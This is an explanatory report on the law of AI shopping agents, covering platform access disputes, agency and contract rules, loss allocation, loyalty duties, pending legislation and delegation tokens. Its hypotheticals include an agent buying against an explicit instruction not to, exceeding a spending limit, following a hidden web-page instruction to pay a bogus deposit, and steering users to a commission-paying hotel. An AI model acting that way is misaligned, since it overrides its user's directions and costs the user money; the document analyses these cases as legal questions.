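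This is a good objection to the comparison with Safari. It is less persuasive as a description of delegation, because people often let whoever runs the errand choose the shop. If Ruth sends her brother out for paper towels, he chooses where to buy them, but he is still buying them for her. Amazon's example shows that the agent had discretion, but Amazon would still need to argue that using discretion makes Perplexity the visitor.

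On 10 September, the appeals court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the judges. The judges had confined their ruling to the record before them, so a different account of how the software works could matter a good deal.

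In the same few days, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon told customers who sent Muse to shop there that an unauthorised agent breached its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin notes that Amazon was now relying on contract law rather than hacking law in both disputes.

A contract claim would probably be against the customer. IAPP observes that Amazon's conditions on agents apply to its users, not to outside companies such as Perplexity. The appeals judges wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments added to McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could bring claims against them as well.

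Ruth would more likely lose her account than be sued. Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers who use agents against its rules, although nothing in the court record suggests that it has closed any over the Assistant. Amazon may prefer to sue Perplexity because closing accounts would lose it paying customers.

The August ruling therefore only partly answers Ruth's question. Her permission may protect her assistant's provider from a hacking claim, but the ticket site can still refuse the assistant, which would then be unable to make a purchase that Ruth wants and has permitted.

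### The same errand on the provider's server

Many agents don't work through the user's own browser. ChatGPT's agent mode, for example, uses a virtual computer that OpenAI runs. If Ruth signs in to Amazon there and asks for paper towels, the requests to Amazon come from a machine OpenAI controls.

She still has the same account, gives the same instruction and gets the same towels, but the provider's computer now communicates directly with Amazon's. This removes the fact that the judges relied on most heavily. Amazon could argue that the provider is in the same position as Power, and that its access became unauthorised once Amazon objected.

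The provider could still argue that the Assistant was a tool because it carried out a customer's instructions, and that running it on a rented machine didn't change that. People who shop using a remote desktop or an online password manager don't assume that the company providing it is the shopper. Cooley nevertheless advises developers that agents carry greater legal risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay.

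A rule based on location would also be easy to get around. A provider could keep all the decisions on its servers and pass the final requests through the user's phone. The provider would have just as much control, and Amazon would be no safer.

### Whose errand is it?

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes a test that doesn't depend on where the software runs. If an agent follows its user's directions, courts should presume that the agent's provider shares the user's right to access the service, but only for that task. The service could defeat the presumption by showing that the provider had used a particular visit for its own purposes. The idea comes from agency law, which limits authority to act for someone to what the job requires.

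Wu gives three reasons. An account holder can normally let others act for her. A person who is allowed in does not become a trespasser because of her choice of software. And because the CFAA is a criminal law, people should be able to tell in advance whether they are breaking it, which they can't do if the answer depends on which machine a program uses.

On the evidence so far, Wu's argument would protect Perplexity. Judge Chesney had found that the Assistant sent data to Perplexity's servers to carry out customers' requests. Wu argues that disguising the Assistant makes no difference, because Amazon aimed its block at the software and the customers' logins remained valid. Wu acknowledges that *Van Buren* didn't settle whether such a block counts as a gate.

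The table compares the ruling with Wu's test. In each case Ruth has an Amazon account and Amazon has objected to the agent.

| What happens | After the August ruling | Under Wu's test |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in Ruth's browser buys the towels she picked on Amazon | Ruth accesses Amazon, and the provider probably doesn't | The provider shares her right to enter |
| She asks for towels, and the agent in her browser picks Amazon | Probably the same, though Amazon disputes it | Probably the same, because buying towels is still her errand |
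| An agent on the provider's server buys the towels | Open | The provider shares her right to enter |
| The agent on the server also copies her order history for the provider's market research | Open | The provider loses her protection for the copying |

The test treats the first and third cases alike, as it should, but it would be hard to apply. A shop doesn't see what the user asked for, so it can't easily tell whether a visit served her. Wu replies that the shop can examine the requests its servers receive and obtain the rest during a lawsuit. Amazon can afford to do that, but Ruth's ticket site may not be able to.

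Many visits also serve both the user and the provider. For example, the agent might buy the towels from a shop that pays its provider a commission, or the provider might keep the session to improve its product. The presumption will protect very few commercial agents if any benefit to the provider counts against the provider. If only an entirely separate project counts, providers can do a good deal of their own business during a user's errand. Courts would have to choose a point in between, and Wu's example of an agent that uses a customer's login for the provider's commercial projects settles only the clear cases.

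An agent can also serve its user faithfully and still harm the service. Ruth's assistant might check the ticket page every second, and so might thousands of others. A planted instruction might also make it do something that neither she nor the provider wanted. Wu answers that services have better remedies than hacking law, including blocking traffic, closing accounts, and suing for breach of contract or misuse of their information. This answer is reasonable for a commercial dispute between two large companies, but it means the test would leave much of the question of whether an agent may enter open.

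### Security, customers and advertising

Amazon refuses outside agents partly to protect customers and partly to protect its business. A shop that can't tell an agent from a customer will find it harder to spot a stolen account, since an agent and a thief may both behave unlike the account's owner. An agent with a customer's login may also see her addresses and past orders. According to Constantin, Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and scrapes data from their accounts. Meta had already said that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Both claims could be true, because a provider can store a password where its language model can't read it.

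Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products chosen without using their shopping history. This may sometimes lead to worse purchases, but that is for the customer to decide. Ruth isn't harmed by getting her agent's choice if she prefers it to Amazon's.

Advertising gives Amazon another reason to keep agents out. Sellers pay it to show their products to shoppers, but an agent may read the page in the shopper's place, and the models that Allouah and colleagues tested gave less weight to sponsored products. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Perplexity has criticised "the pervasive advertising" on Amazon. Perplexity also has commercial motives, since a company whose agent handles the shopping can take over part of Amazon's relationship with its customers.

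Users have an interest in choosing their own software. The digital-rights group EFF supported Perplexity in court, arguing that customers, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026). If a website could make using a program count as hacking just by objecting to it, it might be able to do the same to ad blockers and software that reads pages aloud to blind people.

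A veto would also let large shops favour their own agents. Wu notes that Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' websites, and cites a report that some brands were upset that it included their products without permission. Amazon's position would be more consistent if it let each retailer decide first whether to be included.

None of this shows that every service should have to admit every agent. Goldman notes that website operators need to keep out hostile traffic, but tend to claim more control than they need when the law allows it. If agents identify themselves, a service can refuse the dangerous ones without refusing them all. It can also refuse a competitor's agent more easily, so Perplexity had a reason not to identify its agent that had nothing to do with deceiving customers.

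### Banks and the customer's representative

Banks and brokers have stronger security reasons than shops to block outside agents, because someone who takes control of an agent could empty an account. But lawmakers have given bank customers rights that Amazon's customers lack.

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 entitles consumers to obtain their financial records, and its definition of a consumer includes an agent or representative acting for an individual. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued detailed rules under the Act in 2024, then reopened them in 2025 and asked who should count as a representative. A broad definition might include an AI agent's provider, while a narrow one might include it only if it owed the customer duties like a trustee's. Either way, the right covers only information, so it would not entitle Ruth's assistant to move money or sell shares.

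The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, and Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 let customers use an outside company to read their payment accounts or start payments. A bank may refuse such a company only for objective reasons, such as evidence of fraud or unauthorised access. The company must be authorised by or registered with a regulator, and must identify itself to the bank.

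These rules treat a regulated company as acting for the customer, whether or not it uses AI. They don't help an agent that impersonates Ruth, even if she has agreed to everything it does. They cover only payment accounts, so a broker has more freedom to block agents from an ordinary share-dealing account.

### Access on agreed terms

Shops and providers can avoid most of these disputes by agreeing in advance on how agents may access the shops' websites. Amazon argues for something similar. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, saying those apps should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

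Several companies have built systems for this. According to Wu, Shopify's "Agentic Storefronts", launched in December 2025, let AI agents find products and buy them through Shopify's checkout. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets merchants sell through agents while remaining the seller of record. AP2 is another such system.

An agreement could require the agent to identify itself, limit how often it visits and forbid it to copy anything beyond the order. The shop could give the agent accurate prices and stock levels, so it wouldn't have to work them out from screenshots. If the agent misbehaved, the shop could sue the provider for breach of contract, which is simpler than arguing over who accessed a computer.

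However, the shop and the provider negotiate these terms, usually without the user. Ruth's assistant might then search only shops that have a deal with its provider. Smaller providers may also struggle to get such deals. Constantin notes that Amazon and Meta were already business partners when Amazon blocked Muse.

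## Who is bound and who pays when an agent gets it wrong

Suppose a ticket site lets Ruth's assistant in and the assistant buys the wrong tickets. Contract law determines whether Ruth has to accept them and pay. Rules on payments, consumer protection and negligence determine whether she can pass the loss to her bank, the provider or somebody else. So she may be bound by the purchase and still have a claim to get her money back.

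### Authority among people

Courts have long dealt with people who act for others, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) is an influential summary of the US rules. Under these rules, an agent is a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

An agent has actual authority to take an action when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to take that action. This includes the steps a job implies. In Open Casebook's example, someone asked to repair a car's brakes may have authority to order the parts, but not to open a laboratory to develop a new kind of brake.

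Apparent authority binds Ruth if a seller reasonably believes that someone may act for her and that belief comes from something she said or did, even if she had privately forbidden the purchase. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may order new products for the bar. Her word alone would not be enough under the Restatement's definition, but the distributor can rely on her because the owner put her in a job whose holders normally place orders. If the owner dismisses her on Monday and doesn't tell the distributor, an order she places on Tuesday may still bind the bar.

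A person can become bound by an unauthorized act by ratifying it afterwards. Suppose Ruth's brother books a cottage in her name without asking. She owes nothing at first, but if she learns the terms and decides to keep the booking, the law treats him as having had authority from the start. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a conscious decision to approve the act, with full knowledge of what happened. The person who acted must also have been an agent or claimed to be one. In a case reported by the American Law Institute, a marketing firm sent unlawful text messages and the recipient sued five other companies. The court held that a company could not ratify the messages unless the firm had acted, or claimed to act, as its agent.

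### Why the law treats a program as an instrument

Only a person, which in law includes a company, can be an agent in this sense. As Wu explains, the Restatement treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, because a program can't have rights or obligations. It also can't agree to act for Ruth, and it has no money to pay her if it fails to do what she needs.

This can leave Ruth worse off than if she had sent her brother. If he spends more than she allowed, and the seller had no good reason to think he had permission, she isn't bound. If her AI assistant overspends, she can't blame a second person in the same way. The seller may argue that she chose the tool, so the orders it places count as hers.

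The comparison with a tool also fits badly in some respects. People usually control their tools, but the provider trains the assistant, writes its hidden instructions and can change it overnight. The assistant may choose the seller and negotiate the terms, and the provider may earn a commission when it picks one hotel over another. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that the technical idea of an agent only partly matches the legal one.

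Courts could instead treat the provider as Ruth's legal agent, since a company can be one. Stanford HAI thinks this is unlikely under existing common law, because a principal has to control what the agent does, and users have too little control over the provider. So the provider probably doesn't owe Ruth an agent's duties, and the software can't owe them either.

### Contracts made by software

US law settled decades ago that programs can form contracts. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. In the version on the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* page, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is an automated program, not an agent in the older legal sense. The law firm Proskauer notes that the Act applies only when both sides have agreed to deal electronically.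 The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also accepts contracts made by programs, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

Ruth therefore can't get out of a purchase just because no human clicked "buy". The seller still has to show that the order was hers, for example by pointing to her login or a security check.

The state Act also lets people undo some mistaken orders. If Ruth types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's automated site, and the site gives her no chance to correct the mistake, she can undo the order if she tells the shop promptly, returns the goods as it reasonably asks and has not benefited from them. But the rule covers only errors that a human makes while dealing with somebody else's program. If Ruth's own assistant orders 11, she has to rely on the general law of mistake. The rule could therefore give more help to a self-employed florist who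 mistypes a price while dealing with Ruth's assistant than to Ruth herself.

The United Nations has produced a more recent set of rules. UNCITRAL (2024), the UN's commission on trade law, wrote a model law on automated contracting that countries can adopt, and the UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) resolution endorsed it without a vote that December. It has no force until a country enacts it. Its main rules are short:

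- A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the system did.
- The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action it was.
- If they haven't, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.
- An unexpected result is not enough to change this.

When several people are involved, UNCITRAL's official guide to the model law suggests identifying that person by looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Ruth would usually be the best candidate, even though the provider runs the software. But identifying her this way only links the order to her. What she owes depends on other law, and the model law doesn't affect any claim she has against the provider.

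Under an optional article, the seller can't rely on an action if Ruth could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. If her assistant orders twelve washing machines for a one-bedroom flat, a shop that realises she didn't expect this can't simply keep the money. According to the guide, the article also covers unexpected actions caused by an outsider interfering with the system.

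Under the US rules and the model law, Ruth is in general bound when three conditions hold:

1. The purchase is attributable to her, because she used the assistant to make purchases of this kind or led the seller reasonably to believe that it could make them.
2. The order and the seller's response form a contract under the ordinary rules.
3. She has no ordinary defence, such as fraud, a mistake the seller knew about or a legal right to cancel.

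A person can be bound by an order her AI assistant places even if she never saw the order or wanted the goods. She is usually not bound if a thief steals the assistant's credentials and places the order.

An example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) tests the first condition. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. She can argue that she used the agent only to search. The shop can reply that she had connected her account and a payment method, and that it received no notice of the ban. The shop has the better argument if she had let the agent buy there before. Even accurate records from each company may not settle the dispute, because only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy.

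Mistakes are also difficult because contract law often depends on what each side knew, and a program doesn't know anything in the legal sense. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange let a trading program sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades. The judges looked at what the program's author had known when writing it, found no intention to exploit a mistake and held that the exchange had broken its contract. That method works less well for a language model than for a program that follows fixed rules, because the model's developers never considered the particular purchase.

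### The $5,000 holiday

Suppose Ruth is the user in Wagman's holiday example. Her assistant has spent $4,800 of the $5,000 budget on a trip for the wrong weekend, with the distant hotel and flights that don't include checked bags. Every merchant has supplied what the assistant ordered.

Ruth is probably bound by all of it. The airline had no reason to think she wanted a different weekend, and the hotel never promised to be near the beach. She has a better argument about the bags if the airline's agent hid the change or misdescribed it. A right to cancel may help her more than contract law. US rules require airlines either to hold a fare or to allow free cancellation for 24 hours, if the customer books directly and at least a week before departure. In the European Union and Britain, the 14-day right to cancel most online purchases doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for particular dates.

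Her bank is unlikely to refund her either:

- **US debit cards and bank transfers.** The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits her losses from a transfer that somebody else started without actual authority and that brought her no benefit. If the assistant is her tool, she started these transfers herself.
- **US credit cards.** Her liability for unauthorised use is at most $50. But use doesn't count as unauthorised if the person had actual, implied or apparent authority, so the law of agency comes back in. She can also dispute goods that a merchant failed to deliver as agreed, which didn't happen here.
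- **EU and British payments.** A bank must normally refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, and consent has to take the form that she and the bank agreed on. Ruth gave hers.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) similarly reports that a shopper's grounds for disputing an agent's purchase differ between credit and debit cards. Ruth's choice of card can therefore affect who pays for her assistant's mistake.

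The table changes one fact at a time. Legislators wrote most of these rules before AI agents existed, so several answers are debatable.

| What changes | Contract with the merchant | US payment rules | EU and British payment rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant spends $5,400 | Usually binding, unless the merchant could see the limit | A refund is unlikely if Ruth gave the assistant access to her account or card | A refund is possible if the limit was part of the consent she agreed with her bank |
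| A hidden instruction on a web page misleads it | Ruth can probably cancel if the merchant planted the instruction, but not if the merchant was innocent | Disputed for transfers; a credit card helps if nothing arrives | Disputed; Britain's rules on scams may help |
| The hotel pays its provider a commission | Usually binding | No refund | No refund |

#### Over the budget

Suppose the flights cost $2,300 and the hotel $3,100. The flights alone are within Ruth's budget, but the hotel brings the total to $5,400, which is over it. If the limit exists only in Ruth's instructions to her assistant, the hotel has no reason to suspect that the booking exceeds it, because the hotel sees only its own bill.

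The rules for human agents lead to much the same result. The American Law Institute states that a principal the seller didn't know about can't rely on private instructions that cut the agent's authority below what the seller would reasonably have expected. When an assistant signs in as Ruth, the seller knows about her but not about the assistant, yet is just as unaware of any private limit she set. Ruth would be in a stronger position if the merchant or wallet had received a signed mandate containing the limit and ignored it.

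Under US rules on bank transfers, if a customer gives a relative her card and code and the relative takes more than she agreed to, the customer bears the whole loss until she tells the bank that the relative may no longer use the account. A bank could apply the same reasoning to an AI assistant or to the provider that runs it.

European and British customers may also be able to claim back some payments that go through a merchant, if they authorised the payment without fixing the exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. They have eight weeks to ask. Ruth could argue that she authorised only a holiday of up to $5,000, but her bank could answer that the assistant confirmed the exact price of the hotel before paying.

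#### A hidden instruction

Suppose a travel page contains invisible text instructing agents to send a $900 deposit for a villa, and Ruth's agent sends it. If the villa's owner planted the text, the owner knew Ruth hadn't meant to book, so she should be able to cancel. If an outsider planted it without the owner's knowledge, Ruth is more likely to be bound, because the owner received what looked like a normal booking.

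If the villa doesn't exist, contract law matters less to Ruth than whether she can get her money back. A credit card company should treat the case as non-delivery. For a bank transfer, it matters whether the law treats her like someone who fell for a lie or someone who lost her card. In the United States, if a fraudster persuades someone to send money, she has usually authorised the transfer. If he obtains her login by deception and sends the money himself, the transfer is unauthorised and she has protection. In Ruth's case, the fraudster never had her login, but he directed the software that was using it.

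The payment seems similar to one made by a criminal who takes control of Ruth's computer and pays himself from it. Few people would say that she had authorised that payment, even though the computer is her instrument. Treating the assistant as her instrument suggests that she authorised the payment through a tool that somebody had fooled, but this comparison seems less close, since she never decided to pay for a villa and no one deceived her into deciding to. A bank would object that it can't tell a misled agent from a badly instructed one.

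Britain has protected many victims of the first kind since October 2024. Payment firms must normally refund up to £85,000 to consumers whom criminals trick into making domestic bank transfers, and the sending and receiving firms share the cost. The rules are written for cases where the consumer is deceived, so a bank might argue that they don't apply when the consumer's assistant is deceived instead. It would be odd for Ruth to have less protection because the criminal deceived her through her assistant.

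#### A commission from the hotel

Suppose the assistant chose the distant hotel because that hotel pays the provider a 15% commission. Payment law gives Ruth no remedy, because she authorised the charge and the hotel had a room for her. The hotel contract probably stands. Her complaint is against the provider, and it depends on whether the provider owed her a duty of loyalty.

### Who could bear the loss

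No existing rule determines who pays when an agent's purchase stays within its spending authority but doesn't serve the user's purpose. Wagman lists five parties who might: the user who gave an unclear instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the merchant whose agent got the user's agent to accept worse terms, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment company that carried out the transaction.

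The user bears the loss unless she can prove a claim against someone else. US courts often refuse to award damages for carelessness that costs people only money, and the provider's terms may limit what it owes. The EU's new product liability rules cover software in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They apply to injury, damaged property and lost data, so they don't cover a disappointing holiday. British consumers have a somewhat better claim, because businesses must provide paid services with reasonable care and skill and can't contract out of that duty. The user would still have to show that an assistant from a careful provider would have avoided the mistake.

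Wagman suggests assigning each loss in advance to whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. Suppose assistants book the wrong dates on one trip in 200 and each mistake costs $1,800, for an average loss of $9 a trip. The provider could compare each booking with the user's calendar for 10 cents and catch 80% of these mistakes, saving $7.20 a trip. Ruth could spend $2 worth of her time checking each booking and catch 90%, saving $8.10. The provider's check has the larger net benefit, at $7.10 against $6.10. Once it is in place, Ruth's check would save only another $1.62 on average, less than the $2 it costs her.

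The hotel is different, because Ruth knows whether a 40-minute journey to the beach would spoil her holiday and could say so in a few words. Having the provider ask every customer about every possible preference would use up much of the time the assistant was meant to save. For the missing bags, the airline was in the best position to prevent the problem, by stating the change clearly. Making the provider pay for every bad trip would therefore put some losses on the wrong party.

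The card industry has shifted losses in this way before. In the United States, when a criminal used a copy of a card's magnetic stripe in a shop, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. From October 2015, card networks placed many of these losses on the bank or the shop, whichever had not adopted chips. A shop with an old card reader could then have to pay for fraud that a new reader would have stopped, which gave it a reason to upgrade. Wagman argues that clear rules for agents would also let companies price the risk and insure it.

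But the networks had an easy test, because a shop either had a chip reader or didn't. There is no similar test for whether an assistant misread Ruth or she explained herself badly. The closest equivalent would be a rule about specific safeguards. For example, an AI provider would pay if it let an agent exceed a recorded spending limit, and a wallet provider would pay if it ignored a signed mandate. PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. A safeguard rule would deal with the $5,400 trip but not the wrong beach.

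### What if users stop being careful?

If the provider refunds every disappointing trip, Ruth has less reason to explain what she wants or check what she approves. She might also change her mind about the holiday and blame the assistant. Careful customers would pay for careless ones through higher prices. Providers might respond by asking for approval so often that people stop reading the requests, or by refusing to book anything non-refundable.

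These are good reasons to limit refunds. Ruth could bear the first $50 of a loss, as US credit card customers may have to for unauthorised use, or lose her refund if she approved the wrong dates after seeing them next to the right ones. But making users pay doesn't reliably make them careful. In the tests of approval prompts, many people approved unsafe actions even though nobody had promised to compensate them. And when the provider can check easily and well, it is sensible for the user not to repeat the check.

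Deciding who should pay is harder when the provider is small. A large company can spread the cost of a few agent errors over millions of users, but someone who gives away agent software can't. If the law made both pay in full, it might leave users with only a few large providers. If it exempted small providers, their users would have to bear the losses themselves or buy insurance.

Proving what happened will also be expensive when each company holds part of the record. Fortune's article proposes linking the user's account, the agent and the task in a signed record, and connecting that record to the shop's and the payment company's. It also proposes a check before each action and records that show whether they were changed later. These measures would settle the shirt case, where the instruction was clear, but not a dispute over what Ruth meant by "near the beach".

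### A duty of loyalty

Human agents must do more than stay within their authority. The American Law Institute's rules require an agent to act for the principal's benefit, take no material benefit from a third party because of the agent's position, and use the principal's confidential information for no one else. The principal can consent to an exception, but only if the agent has acted in good faith and disclosed the important facts. An estate agent who secretly took money from a buyer would be in breach even if the house sold for a fair price.

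Stanford HAI argues that legislators should impose a similar duty on the companies that develop and deploy consumer agents. It would cover only what a company does while its agent is acting for a user. HAI would start with finance and healthcare, where many businesses already have such duties, and proposes four obligations:

- Disclose commercial relationships that could affect the agent's choices.
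- Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm them.
- Use data from an errand only for that errand, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- Get the user's clear consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Disclosure alone would be simpler, but Ruth couldn't learn from a notice that the provider "may earn a commission" which hotels her assistant rejected. A notice does let people decide whether they mind commissions, and many already use comparison sites that earn them. But HAI points out that disclosure works only if people have the time and skill to evaluate it, and can go elsewhere if they dislike the terms.

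A strict duty could also make agents more expensive. Commissions and advertising can fund a free service, and a provider that had to give them up would probably charge a subscription. Someone who couldn't afford the subscription might prefer a slightly biased assistant to none. The traditional rules allow such an assistant if the user gives meaningful informed consent.

Courts may be reluctant to create the duty themselves. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers*, decided in August 2025, the UK Supreme Court considered car dealers who had arranged loans for their customers while taking commissions from the lenders. It held that the dealers owed the customers no duty of loyalty, because they were pursuing their own interest in selling cars. One customer still won, under a consumer credit law on unfair relationships. A provider that advertises an assistant as working for its user looks less like a car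 dealer, but a court would have to decide whether the difference is enough to create a duty of loyalty.

Even if the duty were clear, Ruth would struggle to prove a breach. She can't see which hotel the assistant would have picked without the commission. The provider could say that the model chose the hotel for its reviews, and it may be impossible to disprove that from one booking.

Suppose tests show that an agent picks a certain hotel for 200 of every 1,000 customers when the hotel pays no commission, and for 300 when it does. The commission has shifted about 100 bookings. If Ruth is one of the 300, the chance that it changed her booking is about one in three. A civil court would normally require her to show that it more likely than not did so, so she would lose a claim for compensation, as would each of the other 299. A regulator that compared thousands of bookings could easily show that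 the agent was steering customers to the hotel.

The traditional duty partly avoids this problem, because an agent that takes a secret commission is in breach whether or not it harmed anyone. Ruth could claim the commission without proving that she would have stayed elsewhere. But she would first have to find out about it, and few people would sue over 15% of a hotel bill. HAI therefore recommends that regulators also enforce the duty, and that companies report serious incidents, including unauthorised actions and financial damage.

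### What lawmakers and regulators had done by December 2026

The most direct proposal in the United States is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July and which went to the commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It was still a bill in early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless Congress passes it first.

Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June. According to his office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), agents could not benefit themselves at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. They would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records for the user. Providers would have to take reasonable steps to make their agents comply. Commissions from affiliate links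 could be acceptable as long as the agent didn't put its own interests ahead of the user's.

Users could not waive these duties, which makes the draft stricter than the traditional law of agency. This would prevent a provider from removing the protection in its terms of service. It would also prevent Ruth from knowingly accepting a biased agent for a lower price.

Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove those that broke the rules and treat each affected user as a separate violation. Counting each user separately addresses the problem of small individual losses. Large platforms would have to give registered agents access on fair terms, which would change the position that Amazon and Perplexity are disputing. However, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the bill as introduced assumes agents will use a separate channel and doesn't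 address those that control the user's own browser.

The firm also notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide a loss among users, sellers, platforms and providers. If an assistant asked for "a good hotel in New York" booked a much more expensive room than the user expected, the same dispute would arise as today. The June draft required the FTC to develop proposals for protecting businesses and the government from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes by agents, but it had no such requirement for consumers' losses.

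The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices. HAI reports that the FTC's cases against AI companies have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about their products' abilities. The FTC's endorsement guidelines require disclosure of connections that might affect how much weight people give a recommendation, but it is unclear how the FTC will apply them to an agent that makes the purchase itself. Warner has also asked the Treasury to develop rules for agents in financial services, according to Biometric Update. Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024, but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law focused on transparency.

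Britain's regulators applied existing law to personal agents in their joint statement of 30 October. The European Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, adopted model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make consumer contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could put in their own contracts. As of May, the institute had not approved that draft. Neither text binds anyone unless legislators or contracting parties adopt it.

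## Passing authority from one agent to another

Sub-delegation is when an agent passes part of its authority to another agent. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to plan a week in Lisbon and lets it spend up to €1,500 over the next seven days. The assistant is poor at comparing hotels, so it gives that part of the job to a hotel-search agent run by another company. The hotel-search agent is still acting for Ruth, unlike an agent that sells rooms for a hotel.

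### Whether the grant covers a helper

Under an old legal maxim, a delegate may not delegate. Someone chosen for their judgement shouldn't hand the job to a stranger without permission from the person who chose them. The law allows exceptions. In California, for example, an agent may pass on purely mechanical tasks, tasks that agents customarily pass on, and tasks the principal has specifically allowed it to delegate. The American Law Institute's test of actual authority, based on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, often leads to a similar answer. Someone who hires a travel agent would expect the agent to use a booking service, but not to let that service decide where they go on holiday.

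These rules apply to software only by analogy, since a program can't be a legal agent. Ruth's grant should therefore state whether her assistant may use helpers and what it may pass on to them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls such rules "meta-permissions". It suggests that an agent sometimes get an outside verifier to approve the transfer, because an agent may be good at its own task but a poor judge of other agents.

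### Limits that a helper can't remove

Attenuation is the rule that authority can shrink but not grow as one agent passes it to another. If an assistant needs to book a hotel for at most €600, it can authorize a hotel agent to spend up to that amount at one booking site within one day, without passing on the rest of its authority.

A token can enforce this without the assistant having to ask for a new one. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues presented a design for such tokens at a security conference in 2014, in *Macaroons*. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add conditions to it, but they can't remove the conditions already there. Suppose Ruth's digital wallet issues one to her assistant at noon on Monday 7 December:

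```
s0 = H(K, id)
s1 = H(s0, "at most €1,500; before noon on 14 December")
s2 = H(s1, "at most €600; before noon on 8 December;
            only at the hotel site")
```

K is a secret key that only the wallet has, and id is a random identifier for this grant. H combines a key with some text to produce a short code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. Each code serves as the key for the next one.

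The wallet gives the assistant the identifier, Ruth's conditions and s1. The assistant adds its own conditions, calculates s2 and passes everything except s1 to the hotel agent. When the hotel agent tries to pay, the wallet starts from K, recalculates the codes and checks that the last one matches s2. It then checks the payment against every condition.

| What the hotel agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
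| Pay €580 at the hotel site on Monday evening | The payment goes through. |
| Pay €700 there | The wallet refuses, because €700 is over the €600 limit. |
| Add a condition that allows €900, then pay €700 | The wallet refuses, because the €600 condition still applies. |
| Delete the assistant's conditions, then pay €700 | The wallet refuses, because the code no longer matches. The agent would need s1 to make one that did. |
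| Pay €580 on Wednesday | The wallet refuses, although Ruth's own grant has five days left. |

The same principle holds for expiry times. Madden (2024) notes in *Macaroons*, a set of slides on using these tokens with OAuth, that the earliest one applies.

Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires K, and anyone with K could rewrite the conditions. The hotel site would have to rely on the wallet to check the token. A thief who copied the hotel agent's token could use it within its limits. A condition can reduce this risk by requiring fresh proof from another service, for example that Ruth hasn't cancelled the trip. Madden lists the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use macaroons. Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless suggest basing tokens for AI agents on macaroons or a similar design called Biscuits, because passing a helper the original credentials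 would give it far more access than it needs.

### Two helpers with €900 each

Suppose the assistant uses one helper for flights and another for the hotel, and lets each spend up to €900. Each grant is narrower than Ruth's, so both satisfy the rule of attenuation. Together they allow €1,800, €300 more than she agreed to. If the flights cost €850 and the hotel €800, each payment meets every condition in its token, but Ruth pays €1,650, which is €150 over her limit.

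Most limits still hold when several helpers share them. If two helpers can only read Ruth's calendar, they can't change it by working together. But to enforce a limit on total spending, a service has to know what everyone has already spent, and a token doesn't contain that information. Even a single helper could pay €500 twice, because a service checks a macaroon's conditions against each request separately.

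The assistant could divide the money in advance, with €900 for flights and €600 for the hotel. The wallet would then need a running total for each helper, but not a joint one. This prevents overspending, but it can also block a trip that is within Ruth's budget. If the flights cost €700 and the hotel €750, the total is only €1,450, but the hotel helper can't pay because its limit is €600.

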